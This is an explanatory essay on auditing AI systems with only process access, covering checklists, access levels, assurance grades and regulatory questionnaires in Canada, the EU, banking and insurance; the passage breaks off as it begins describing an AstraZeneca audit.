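# Checking AI systems by checklist and self-assessment: what it can and cannot establish without access to the model

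## Auditing an AI system without access to the model

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation responsible for it, that ends in a judgement other people can use. Some auditors run the system and study what it does. Others have only process access, which means they can read documents, interview staff and examine procedures, but cannot run the model. They work through a checklist themselves or review one that the developer has already filled in. An assessment based on process access is a process review, whoever performs it.

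Suppose an auditor must assess a system that screens job applicants. The vendor provides a file and arranges separate interviews with the manager responsible for the product and the data scientist who tested it for bias. The auditor cannot submit an application to see how the system scores it.

### What is in the file

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) gives a good idea of what such a file must contain. It was written by staff of the audit firm BABL AI. Since 2022 the firm has used the framework for audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion.

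Much of the file is statistics. The company must define the tool, describe the applicants in its test data and justify the choice of those data. It must also explain what it counts as a favourable outcome, since counting interview invitations can give different results from counting job offers. The file then lists each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that gets the favourable outcome, and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group.

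Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.225, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. BABL AI's criteria require the company to explain why a group is at a disadvantage if its ratio is below 0.8. They also call for a significance test, which for samples of this size is a two-sample z-test. Here z ≈ 1.70, below the customary threshold of 1.96, so chance might explain the gap. The auditor still has to assess the company's written justification.

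The rest concerns the organisation. The company must name a committee or person accountable for the risk of bias, and show that they can influence changes to the product and were doing the job before the audit began. It must also supply a risk assessment, less than a year old, that covers how bias could enter, whom it would affect, and how likely and severe the harm would be. The file might also include a model card or system card, which is a developer's published description of a model or system, its tests and its limits.

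The auditor can redo all of the arithmetic, but the counts of 60 and 45 come from the company. The interviews help a little, because the framework lets an auditor verify evidence by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. These checks would expose a mistake or a crude fabrication, but they would not show how the tool treats an applicant unlike those in the test data.

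### Seven levels of access

In *Towards algorithm auditing* (2024, preprint 2021), Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues place this auditor at the lowest of seven levels. They treat the model as a function f. The inputs on which the developer trained and validated it are x, and the recorded outcomes for those inputs are y. The parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ, and L is the objective used in training. For the screening tool, the levels are roughly as follows.

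| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists, documents and interviews; no calls to f | Read the company's bias test and ask about it |
| 2. Model access (black-box) | f(·), with artificial inputs | Submit invented applications and compare the scores |
| 3. Input access | f(x) | Run the tool on the real applications and compare selection rates |
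| 4. Outcome access (grey-box) | f(x) and y | Compare the tool's errors across groups |
| 5. Parameter control | f_θ(x) and y | Alter the parameters and see whether decisions stay stable |
| 6. Learning goal | L(f_θ(x), y) | Retrain the model on its original objective |
| 7. White-box | All of the above, plus the type and architecture of f | Examine the choice of model, its training and its security |

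The level of access determines which measures of bias an auditor can calculate. The statistical parity difference, a common measure of bias between groups A and B, is P(ŷ = 1 | A) − P(ŷ = 1 | B), where ŷ = 1 means that the tool favours the applicant. Level 3 is enough to calculate it, because it needs only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. Another common measure, the average odds difference, is ½[(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (TPR_A − TPR_B)], where FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool favours and TPR is the share of suitable applicants whom it favours. Calculating this also requires y, a record of who was in fact suitable. At level 1, the auditor has only whichever of these figures the company chose to calculate.

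Writers use "black box" inconsistently. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, list the same seven levels with process access at the bottom, but elsewhere they describe the lowest degree of access as the black box, with no access to the model at all. Koshiyama and colleagues note that some people apply the term to level 4. The term is best kept for level 2, where the auditor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but not its inner workings. White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activity and its training set-up.

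Outside-the-box access is access to information about the model, such as documentation, code, data and internal test results. A process review depends on this information. This kind of access is separate from the scale, because an auditor at any of the seven levels can have a great deal of it or very little.

According to Koshiyama and colleagues, detail (the accuracy and richness of what the auditor can report) increases with each level of the scale, while concealment (the amount of information the company withholds) decreases. They rate level 1 "very high" on concealment and "low" on detail, and level 7 the other way round. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but their ordering is hard to dispute because an auditor at level 7 can do everything an auditor at level 6 can, whereas an auditor at level 6 would need added assumptions to do everything possible at level 7.

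They then suggest that level 1 is "probably" the most appropriate level for low-stakes, low-risk applications. Their example is sales forecasting. It is a modest suggestion, and they offer no evidence for it beyond the ordering itself. Recruitment appears in their table at level 3, so by their own lights the auditor with the file and two interviews is two levels short. (Critics who hold that any audit needs at least black-box access would put the floor at level 2.)

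Their reading of the law doesn't fit the suggestion well. They read the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, as requiring only process access, even though a platform with many millions of users is not a low-stakes case. They read New York's hiring law as requiring level 4. But BABL AI built its criteria for that law around evidence that the company submits, so in practice an auditor may work well below the level that a reader of the statute would expect.

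Auditors can often review only the process behind a system, partly because developers guard trade secrets. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, gives other reasons: firms may be reluctant to cooperate, buyers know less about a system than its developer does, and technical audits take a great deal of time and money. Level 1 work can also begin while the developer is still building the model, so sometimes there is no finished model to query.

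### A level 1 review from start to finish

Level 1, as Koshiyama and colleagues sketch it, begins with a self-assessment by the organisation responsible for the system. The team developing the screening tool would answer questions about explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy, such as whether a rejected applicant can learn the reason and whether anyone has compared selection rates for men and women.

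The next step is to make recommendations, which depend on the stage of development and which of the four topics matters most. A team still collecting data might be advised to balance its sample of applicants better. A team close to launch might get a list of bias measures to track once employers start using the tool. The review ends with documentation that sets out possible monitoring and the checkpoints for reassessing the system.

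In the same paper's outline for level 7, the white-box auditor conducts another audit after the developer has made changes, to confirm that the system now meets its targets. The level 1 outline lacks this step, so the team may record that it rebalanced the sample and do nothing more until the next checkpoint.

BABL AI's auditors can audit a system without running the model. They start with a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system is, then review the evidence against each criterion and ask for more where it is thin. They check whether the evidence is truthful before settling on a final opinion, and the firm publishes the outcome for each criterion.

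### Who assesses, and what they can see

Who performs an assessment and what that person can see are separate questions. BABL AI's auditor is an outsider who works from documents, while a team that fills in its own checklist has full access to the model. We therefore can't assume that an independent audit is deep or that a self-assessment is shallow.

In a law, the word "audit" may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out. The self-assessment is often an impact assessment, which is a structured questionnaire or report on whom a system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation is doing about it. Similarly, either the provider or an outside body may carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements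 before sale or use.

A third-party audit is an assessment against stated criteria by someone independent of the organisation under review. The definition doesn't specify a level of access, so the auditor may have the model's weights or only documents about it. An employer that has bought a tool for screening job applications can usually run applications through it, which amounts to black-box access, but may know very little about how the vendor trained it. Journalists and academics sometimes set up test accounts on a live service, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum describes, and study its behaviour without seeing any internal documents.

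In practice, more independent auditors tend to have less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, says that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but lack the access they need to assess risk. Koshiyama and colleagues recommend white-box access mainly for internal auditors and in-house consultants, because outsiders would need agreements on confidentiality, data and intellectual property. These obstacles are practical, and an independent auditor could in principle have full access.

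Independence also needs a definition, since the company under audit usually pays the auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* counts auditors as independent if they have no contract with the company, or if they are paid under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. It classes work by outside contractors without such safeguards as self-assessment, so a checklist filled in by a consultant hired without them would still be a self-assessment.

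### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, stated at a level that reflects how much evidence the assessor examined. Accountants have long used such levels. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard from the IAASB, the board that sets the profession's auditing rules, defines two for claims other than past financial results.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states that the company "has complied, in all material respects" with the law in question. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied. That statement could be true even if the auditor checked very little, so the standard requires enough work to raise readers' confidence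 by more than a trivial amount. Under the standard, the report should also describe the auditor's work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report would.

For limited assurance, an auditor may rely more on questions to staff and comparisons of figures than for reasonable assurance, and less on testing controls or collecting outside evidence. The auditor may also examine fewer items and use quarterly data where monthly data exist. This work resembles a process review, but the resemblance alone does not show that process access yields limited assurance and model access yields reasonable assurance.

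An assurance grade applies only to a particular claim. The IAASB allows that claim to concern a process, for instance that a company's governance structure met certain criteria over a certain period. An auditor with documents and interviews might well reach reasonable assurance about that, but the same evidence may not support even limited assurance that the company's screening tool treats women fairly. Where the gap in evidence is serious enough, the standard requires the auditor to decline to give a conclusion or to withdraw. *Frontier AI Auditing* is stricter about its own subject, since even the lowest of its four proposed AI Assurance Levels includes the ability to query the model.

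In accounting, detection risk is the chance that an auditor's procedures miss a material error. The corresponding measure for AI reviews is the detection rate, the share of defective systems that a review flags. If 20 of 100 systems have a serious defect and a review flags 8 of them with no false alarms, its detection rate is 40 per cent. Of the 92 systems that get a clean report, 12 are defective, so a system with a clean report has about a 13 per cent chance of a defect, compared with 20 per cent before the review. Auditors seldom report such figures. Under the IAASB standard, the level of assurance is ordinarily not suited to quantification and is a matter of professional judgement.

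### Audit and advice

Both grades of assurance require criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor measures the system or the organisation. BABL AI's framework calls for criteria definite enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on whether the evidence satisfies each one. The four British regulators say that an audit without criteria "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

The IAASB describes consulting as work in which a consultant and client agree on the scope, the consultant finds facts and makes recommendations, and the result is generally for the client's use alone. An assurance engagement has at least three parties: the organisation responsible, the practitioner who examines it, and the people who will rely on the conclusion. In the level 1 review that Koshiyama and colleagues outline, a team assesses itself and receives recommendations. This may be useful to the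 team, but it is closer to consulting than to assurance because a self-assessment has no independent practitioner.

Having audit criteria does not guarantee that failing them has consequences. BABL AI could derive its list of criteria from New York's law, and its auditor can find that a screening tool fails them. But an employer complies with the law if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public, even if the tool failed.

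## Who writes the questions: checklists from regulators and sector bodies

An auditor who can run a model sometimes finds a fault that nobody thought to look for. That is much less likely in a process review, because the auditor sees little beyond the material provided in response to the questions. Suppose a checklist includes the question of whether the vendor of a screening tool has compared selection rates for men and women. The vendor can truthfully answer "yes" even if the comparison showed an impact ratio of 0.75. It would be better to ask for the ratio, the number of applicants it was based on, and the lowest ratio at which the vendor would still have launched the tool.

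Regulators, standards bodies and industry supervisors have written many of the questions now used to check AI systems. Their checklists look alike but differ considerably in who answers, who reads the answers, what evidence a "yes" requires and what happens after a bad answer.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for their own systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring in full, which is unusual and makes the assessment easy to test. Answers to 65 questions add up to a risk score, and answers to another 41 to a mitigation score.

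| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of its maximum, the final score equals the risk score. Otherwise, the final score is 85 per cent of the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV above 75.

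Suppose a department wants a model to sort applications for a disability benefit, and its answers give R = 95. That is 56.2 per cent of the maximum, so the system is at Level III. The team's mitigation answers total 61 points out of 77, or 79.2 per cent, so the score is not reduced. One more point would bring M to 62, or 80.5 per cent. The final score would then drop to 0.85 × 95 = 80.75, which is 47.8 per cent of the maximum, and the system would be at Level II.

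The extra point may stand for a real safeguard, such as an audit trail that the team has just added, or for a generous reading of one question. The score is calculated the same way in both cases. The damage is limited, though, because the discount can lower a system by only one level, and only if the risk score is a little above a boundary. To fall from Level III to Level II, a system needs a risk score between 51 and about 59 per cent.

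A more worrying instruction is that a team that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but on risk questions it means that ignorance makes the system look safer. If the team in the example bought its model from a vendor and could not answer data questions worth 11 points, R would be 84 instead of 95. That is 49.7 per cent, or Level II, with no mitigation. The data questions carry almost a third of the risk points, and they are the ones a buyer is least likely to be able to answer.

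Canadian government departments can answer "yes" without attaching evidence, but the government tells them to be ready to supply documents on request. Privacy officials should review the assessment before publication, and the office of the government's chief information officer oversees compliance. The department publishes the final results on a public portal, where journalists and applicants can read the answers.

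A bad answer can add duties but does not stop a project, even at Level IV. The level determines the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department must consult at least one expert at Levels II and III, so the drop in level in the example would not change that minimum. The drop would affect human involvement more, because the directive behind the questionnaire has required a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. Departments have other duties at every level, including getting legal advice before development, testing the system, monitoring its outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

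The lowest impact level adds little to those common duties. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials prioritise claims records 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The score was not reduced for mitigation and did not need to be, because 30 points already put the system at Level I. The form lists "None" under peer review, notice and gender-based analysis.

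How useful the answers are also depends on when the department gives them. It completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many of its answers can only be intentions, and again before launch to confirm that they match the system it built. The second set of answers is more informative, but it comes from the same department. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then requires updates on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

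### The European Union: from a voluntary list to a condition of sale

In 2020 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, known as ALTAI. Organisations could use it to assess their own AI systems on seven topics, from human oversight to accountability. No regulator had to read the answers and a bad answer had no consequences, so the list was useful mainly to teams that already wanted to find problems.

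The AI Act of 2024 requires providers to carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI system. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas, including recruitment, and classes systems for those uses as high-risk unless an exception applies. For seven of the eight areas, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the provider assesses the system itself under a procedure called internal control, with no outside assessor.

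*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows the system complies, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. The vendor of the screening tool therefore judges the tool largely from documentation the vendor wrote itself.

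However, the file should contain test results. Under Article 9, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This demands more than asking whether testing took place. But the provider chooses the thresholds, provided they are appropriate to the system's purpose. A vendor that set a minimum impact ratio of 0.7 could record 0.75 as a pass, and a regulator who disagreed would have to argue that 0.7 was too low.

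If the system fails the assessment, the provider has to correct it before sale. The consequences of wrongly passing a system depend on an authority noticing the error. Authorities can ask for the documentation and, under certain conditions, for access to the model.

The Act's preamble justifies this reliance on providers by citing outside certifiers' lack of experience with such systems. Legislators therefore limited the certifiers' role, at least at first. The worry was reasonable, and the delays since then have confirmed it. But a shortage of experienced assessors is no reason to think that providers judge their own systems well.

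Biometric systems are the only area of Annex III where outside assessors have a role, but a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may still be able to choose internal control. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the product's assessment rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that manufacturers keep any option those rules give them to rely on standards instead of an outside body.

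### When the provider decides that the rules do not apply

A provider can also conclude that its listed system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

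The exception is never available for a system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. A tool that scores job applicants would almost certainly not qualify, while one that only sorts application files by date might. Much software falls between these two examples, such as tools that summarise, tag or reorder applications, and the vendor makes the first judgement about how much its tool influences who gets hired.

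The provider must write down its assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration duty, but the law firm A&O Shearman recorded during the negotiations that the Council and Parliament had put it back. They did agree to a shorter entry. The older text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, required the provider to summarise its grounds briefly and name the member states where the system was available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* now omits both requirements, but the entry still gives the system's purpose and the condition on which the provider relies.

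This spares the provider little work, since it has to write the full assessment anyway, but it deprives readers of the database of important information. A rejected applicant could learn that a vendor considers its tool a "narrow procedural task" without learning why. An authority can ask for the reasons, but it must first single out that entry. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* described the guidelines as still a draft in July.

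### Later dates and missing standards

The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The 2026 amendments moved the date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There is therefore no record yet of how internal control works under the Act.

Many systems will be exempt from the first round of conformity assessments. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that sells its first copy of a screening tool in November 2027 could still be selling the same design years later. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

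The European Union gives the lack of harmonised standards as one reason for the delay. These technical documents spell out how to meet the Act's requirements, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the documents in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

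The first of the three checks in internal control covers quality management. The second covers whether the system itself meets the requirements, and there is still no harmonised standard for this. The check that most resembles a process review therefore has the firmest criteria, while the provider largely decides questions such as how accurate or robust a screening tool must be.

### Audits of the largest platforms

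The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Koshiyama and colleagues read the Act as requiring only process access, and its wording lends some support to that reading. Platforms must let auditors see all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, but it isn't clear that this includes letting them experiment on a recommendation algorithm.

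This reading conflicts with the detailed rules in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, which the Commission adopted in October 2023 and published in February 2024. The rules include tests among the audit methods, and define a test to include measurements, experiments and checks of algorithmic systems. They also require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two grades that accountants use. An auditor who had only read a platform's policies would struggle to give that grade to a claim about what its algorithm recommends to teenagers. The reading is therefore wrong about the current law, though the mistake is understandable because Koshiyama and colleagues first published their table in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

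The rules give auditors considerable freedom to choose their methods, so the depth of testing can vary between platforms. If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out or explain why it will not.

These audits now matter for the AI Act as well. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, or is one itself, the European Union treats the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit as the "first point of entry" for examining the system. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but the quality of the audit will affect how early the Office learns that something is wrong.

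### Voluntary frameworks

Outside these laws, organisations can choose among several frameworks. Three of the best known differ mainly in what they produce.

| | AI Verify | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The company | The organisation | The organisation, then an outside certifier |
| Who reads the result | Managers, and customers if the company shares it | Usually only the organisation | The certifier; customers see the certificate |
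| What a "yes" requires | Documents for process checks, measurements for technical tests | Whatever the organisation decides to record | Policies, records and interviews that satisfy the certifier |
| What follows a bad answer | A weak result in the report | Nothing automatic | Correction, or no certificate |

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022. A company using the framework answers questions about its processes for each of eleven principles. For fairness, explainability and robustness, it can also run software tests on its own model. Combining the two is valuable because the tests can reveal problems that the answers do not. A vendor might truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it has a procedure for choosing a fairness measure, and then find a wide gap between men and women when it applies that measure.

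AI Verify has no general pass mark. The company also chooses the test data, so it might test its screening tool on applicants who are easier to score than those the tool will assess in practice. The result is still more informative than a checklist alone, because a reader can ask about a number and the data behind it. The tests suit some models better than others. The original software worked on conventional models that classify or predict, and Singapore later added guidance and tools for generative AI.

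The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it does not have to reach any particular result. The framework suits organisations that need help deciding what to examine. NIST offers no certificate for following it, so customers learn very little from a company's claim that it "uses the NIST framework" unless the company also shows them what it measured.

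ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation handles AI. An independent certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what the standard requires. The certificate covers the organisation's processes rather than any one model.

Two certified vendors could follow equally good procedures and sell screening tools with impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.75. The second vendor's management system might still be sound if the vendor had measured the gap, assigned someone to deal with it and recorded a decision to accept it for now. A buyer can learn from the certificate that somebody is responsible for the problem, but would have to ask for the test results to find out how large it is.

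### Banks: reviewing the reviewer

Banks used statistical models to price loans and estimate losses long before most regulators wrote rules for AI. In 2011 US supervisors issued a letter known as SR 11-7, which asked banks to have models checked by people independent of those who built them, and it became the standard reference on the subject. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other federal banking agencies.

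The questions cover how a bank validates its models as well as whether it has a policy. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation includes examining whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and monitoring for decline as customers, products and markets change.

Suppose a model predicted that 3 per cent of a group of loans would default, and 5 per cent did. A validator with the bank's records would see the gap and could recommend recalibrating the model or limiting its use. On Koshiyama and colleagues' scale, the validator has outcome access, which is three levels above process access. A government examiner who later reads the validator's report may have only process access, but the report is based on the validator's much greater access.

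Under the banking guidance, an outside reader can judge whether a competent person inside the bank worked out how the model behaves, and whether the bank acted on the findings, without having to study the model's behaviour directly. This is the guidance's most useful idea for anyone designing a process review. In the guidance, this internal scrutiny is called "effective challenge", and it requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. An examiner can look for signs of all this in documents, for instance by checking whether a validator has ever delayed a launch.

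A bank that buys a model may never see its code, training data or method. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, sound practice still includes understanding the model's design and development data and comparing its outputs with real outcomes, rather than relying on the vendor's marketing material. An employer that buys a screening tool could similarly compare the tool's outputs with its own hiring records.

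The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models.

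### Insurance: a questionnaire for the examiner

In the United States, the states supervise insurers, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In 2025 the association drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for examiners to send to companies, and planned to pilot it in a group of states in 2026.

The draft has four parts. In the first, an insurer reports how widely it uses AI in areas such as pricing, claims and fraud detection. The other three cover its governance, its high-risk systems, and the kinds of data those systems use. Examiners can choose which parts to send each company, so one that uses AI only to route telephone calls might answer little more than the first.

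The insurer fills in the answers, as it would in a self-assessment, but an official chooses the questions, reads the answers and can ask for more. No score decides the outcome. A worrying answer leads to follow-up requests, and state regulators can already examine an insurer's records. For example, an insurer that reports using credit data to set premiums could expect to be asked which customers pay more as a result. Canada's form, by contrast, has the same questions for every department, and a department can give a vague answer without anyone asking for a better one.

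### What sector rules add and leave out

Numerical thresholds are the rarest thing that sector rules add to general ones. Employment is an exception. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact, and the 0.8 in BABL AI's criteria matches it. The banking guidance has no equivalent. Each bank sets its own thresholds for acceptable performance, as providers do under the AI Act.

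Sector guidance names specific tests more often than general frameworks do. A general framework may ask whether an organisation has tested for accuracy. The Federal Reserve mentions testing a model on data from outside the sample used to build it and on data from a different period, as well as back-testing, which compares past predictions with what happened. A bank that has tested its credit model only on the loans used to build it cannot easily convince an examiner who knows these tests that its work was thorough.

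The examiner's knowledge probably matters more than the wording of the questions. Someone who has read the loss forecasts of twenty banks will notice one that is oddly low. A national authority that receives files on screening tools, exam-marking software and systems for allocating benefits has much less to compare each one with. Canada tries to make up for this by requiring peer review above Level I, although one expert can be enough even at Level III.

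Specialised supervisors look for the harms that their field already recognises and can miss others. The banking guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A credit model that wrongly rejects applicants from one neighbourhood may cost the bank almost nothing, so it may count as a small risk under that definition. Other laws forbid discrimination in lending, but a reviewer using only the model-risk guidance could give such a model a good report.

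SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and some AI, but it also omits generative and agentic AI, such as chatbots and systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agencies call these tools "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to decide on suitable controls under their existing governance. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information on the subject. Until they issue more specific guidance, a bank that uses a language model to answer customers has to write most of the questions itself.

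## The case for relying on process review

Some scholars of regulation think that letting a bank write its own questions is often the most sensible approach, provided that someone checks whether the bank asks hard questions and acts on the answers. Their theory comes from fields such as food safety and chemical accident prevention, where regulators faced a similar problem long before they had to think about AI.

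### Requiring a plan instead of a result

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule tells the firm which equipment or methods to use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A management-based rule requires the firm to study the hazards in its own operations and plan how to control them. Some management-based rules also require the firm to carry out the plan.

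The main example used to support process review is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told each plant to find the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit at each one, monitor those points, and record what it did when it exceeded a limit. The plant chooses the limits, and inspectors can read its plan and records.

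According to the theory, performance rules work well when the government can easily measure results, and technology rules work well when firms are alike and change slowly. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither condition holds, because the firm then knows much more than the regulator about what could go wrong and how to prevent it.

Knowing more does not make a firm willing to act, so Coglianese and Lazer also model its incentives. In their model, C is the cost of planning and M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after it has planned, so it must use the expected payoff, E(M), to decide whether to plan.

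| Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > C | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing | Voluntary schemes for cutting industrial waste |
| No: E(M) < C | Yes: M > 0 | Planning | Massachusetts' law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes: E(M) > C | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan | A firm looks for savings and finds a costly way to pollute less |
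| No: E(M) < C | No: M < 0 | Both | Food safety |

Massachusetts makes firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them follow the plan. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer think cases like food safety, where the regulator must enforce both planning and implementation, are probably more common.

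Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. Suppose a study has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will do the study if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a danger to the public that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, E(M) falls to −$100,000, and the firm is better off not doing the study. The vendor of a screening tool is in the same position if it must fix any bias it finds but has no duty to look for bias.

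The record in food safety is mixed. *Salmonella* in meat fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent after the new rules, depending on the product, although Coglianese and Lazer warn that these figures do not control for other causes. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all of which had an incomplete analysis of hazards. Its inspectors were in every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Any regulator that plans to supervise AI by reading plans should expect the same difficulty.

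Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI meets the theory's conditions. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, they change quickly, and their developers know more about them than regulators do. A fixed rule can therefore fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by using postcode as a proxy, and the ban may stop developers from checking whether it does. Coglianese and Crum would instead require firms to manage the risks of their own systems, with people overseeing those systems throughout development and use.

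They concede in a footnote that narrow tools can still face performance tests, so an AI-assisted braking system, for example, should pass the same test as any other brakes. This concession is important because a screening tool is also narrow, and anyone with its decisions and the applicants' groups can calculate an impact ratio in minutes. The first condition therefore fails on that question, and the theory supports asking for the result. It gives much stronger support to process review of general-purpose models, which have too many uses for any single test to cover.

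### Causes that tests do not show

A second argument for process review is that a test of outputs may reveal a fault without revealing its cause. Coglianese and Crum mention an experimental hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned because it recommended too many men. A comparison of selection rates would have exposed the problem. The algorithm favored men because Amazon had trained it on past applicants, who were overwhelmingly men. A reviewer could have found that out by asking where the data came from.

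Sometimes the cause of an accident lies outside the software. In 2018 a self-driving car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her or predict whether she would cross the car's path. The backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Tests might have revealed the software's flaw, but they could not have shown whether the company had any means of keeping its drivers attentive. A reviewer could have asked the drivers and their managers about this.

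Process review can also begin before there is a model to test. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) cites an estimate that fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. The estimate is an upper limit for ordinary software, but the same reasoning applies to AI systems. If a team learns early that its data contain few women, it can collect more data on women before training. If it learns this after training, it also has to retrain the model and repeat its tests, probably close to the launch date.

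### The AstraZeneca audit

Mökander and Floridi mainly study an audit at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees. In November 2020 the company published principles for its use of data and AI, which it said should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. In the last quarter of 2021 it hired a large professional services firm to assess how far AstraZeneca had put these principles into practice.

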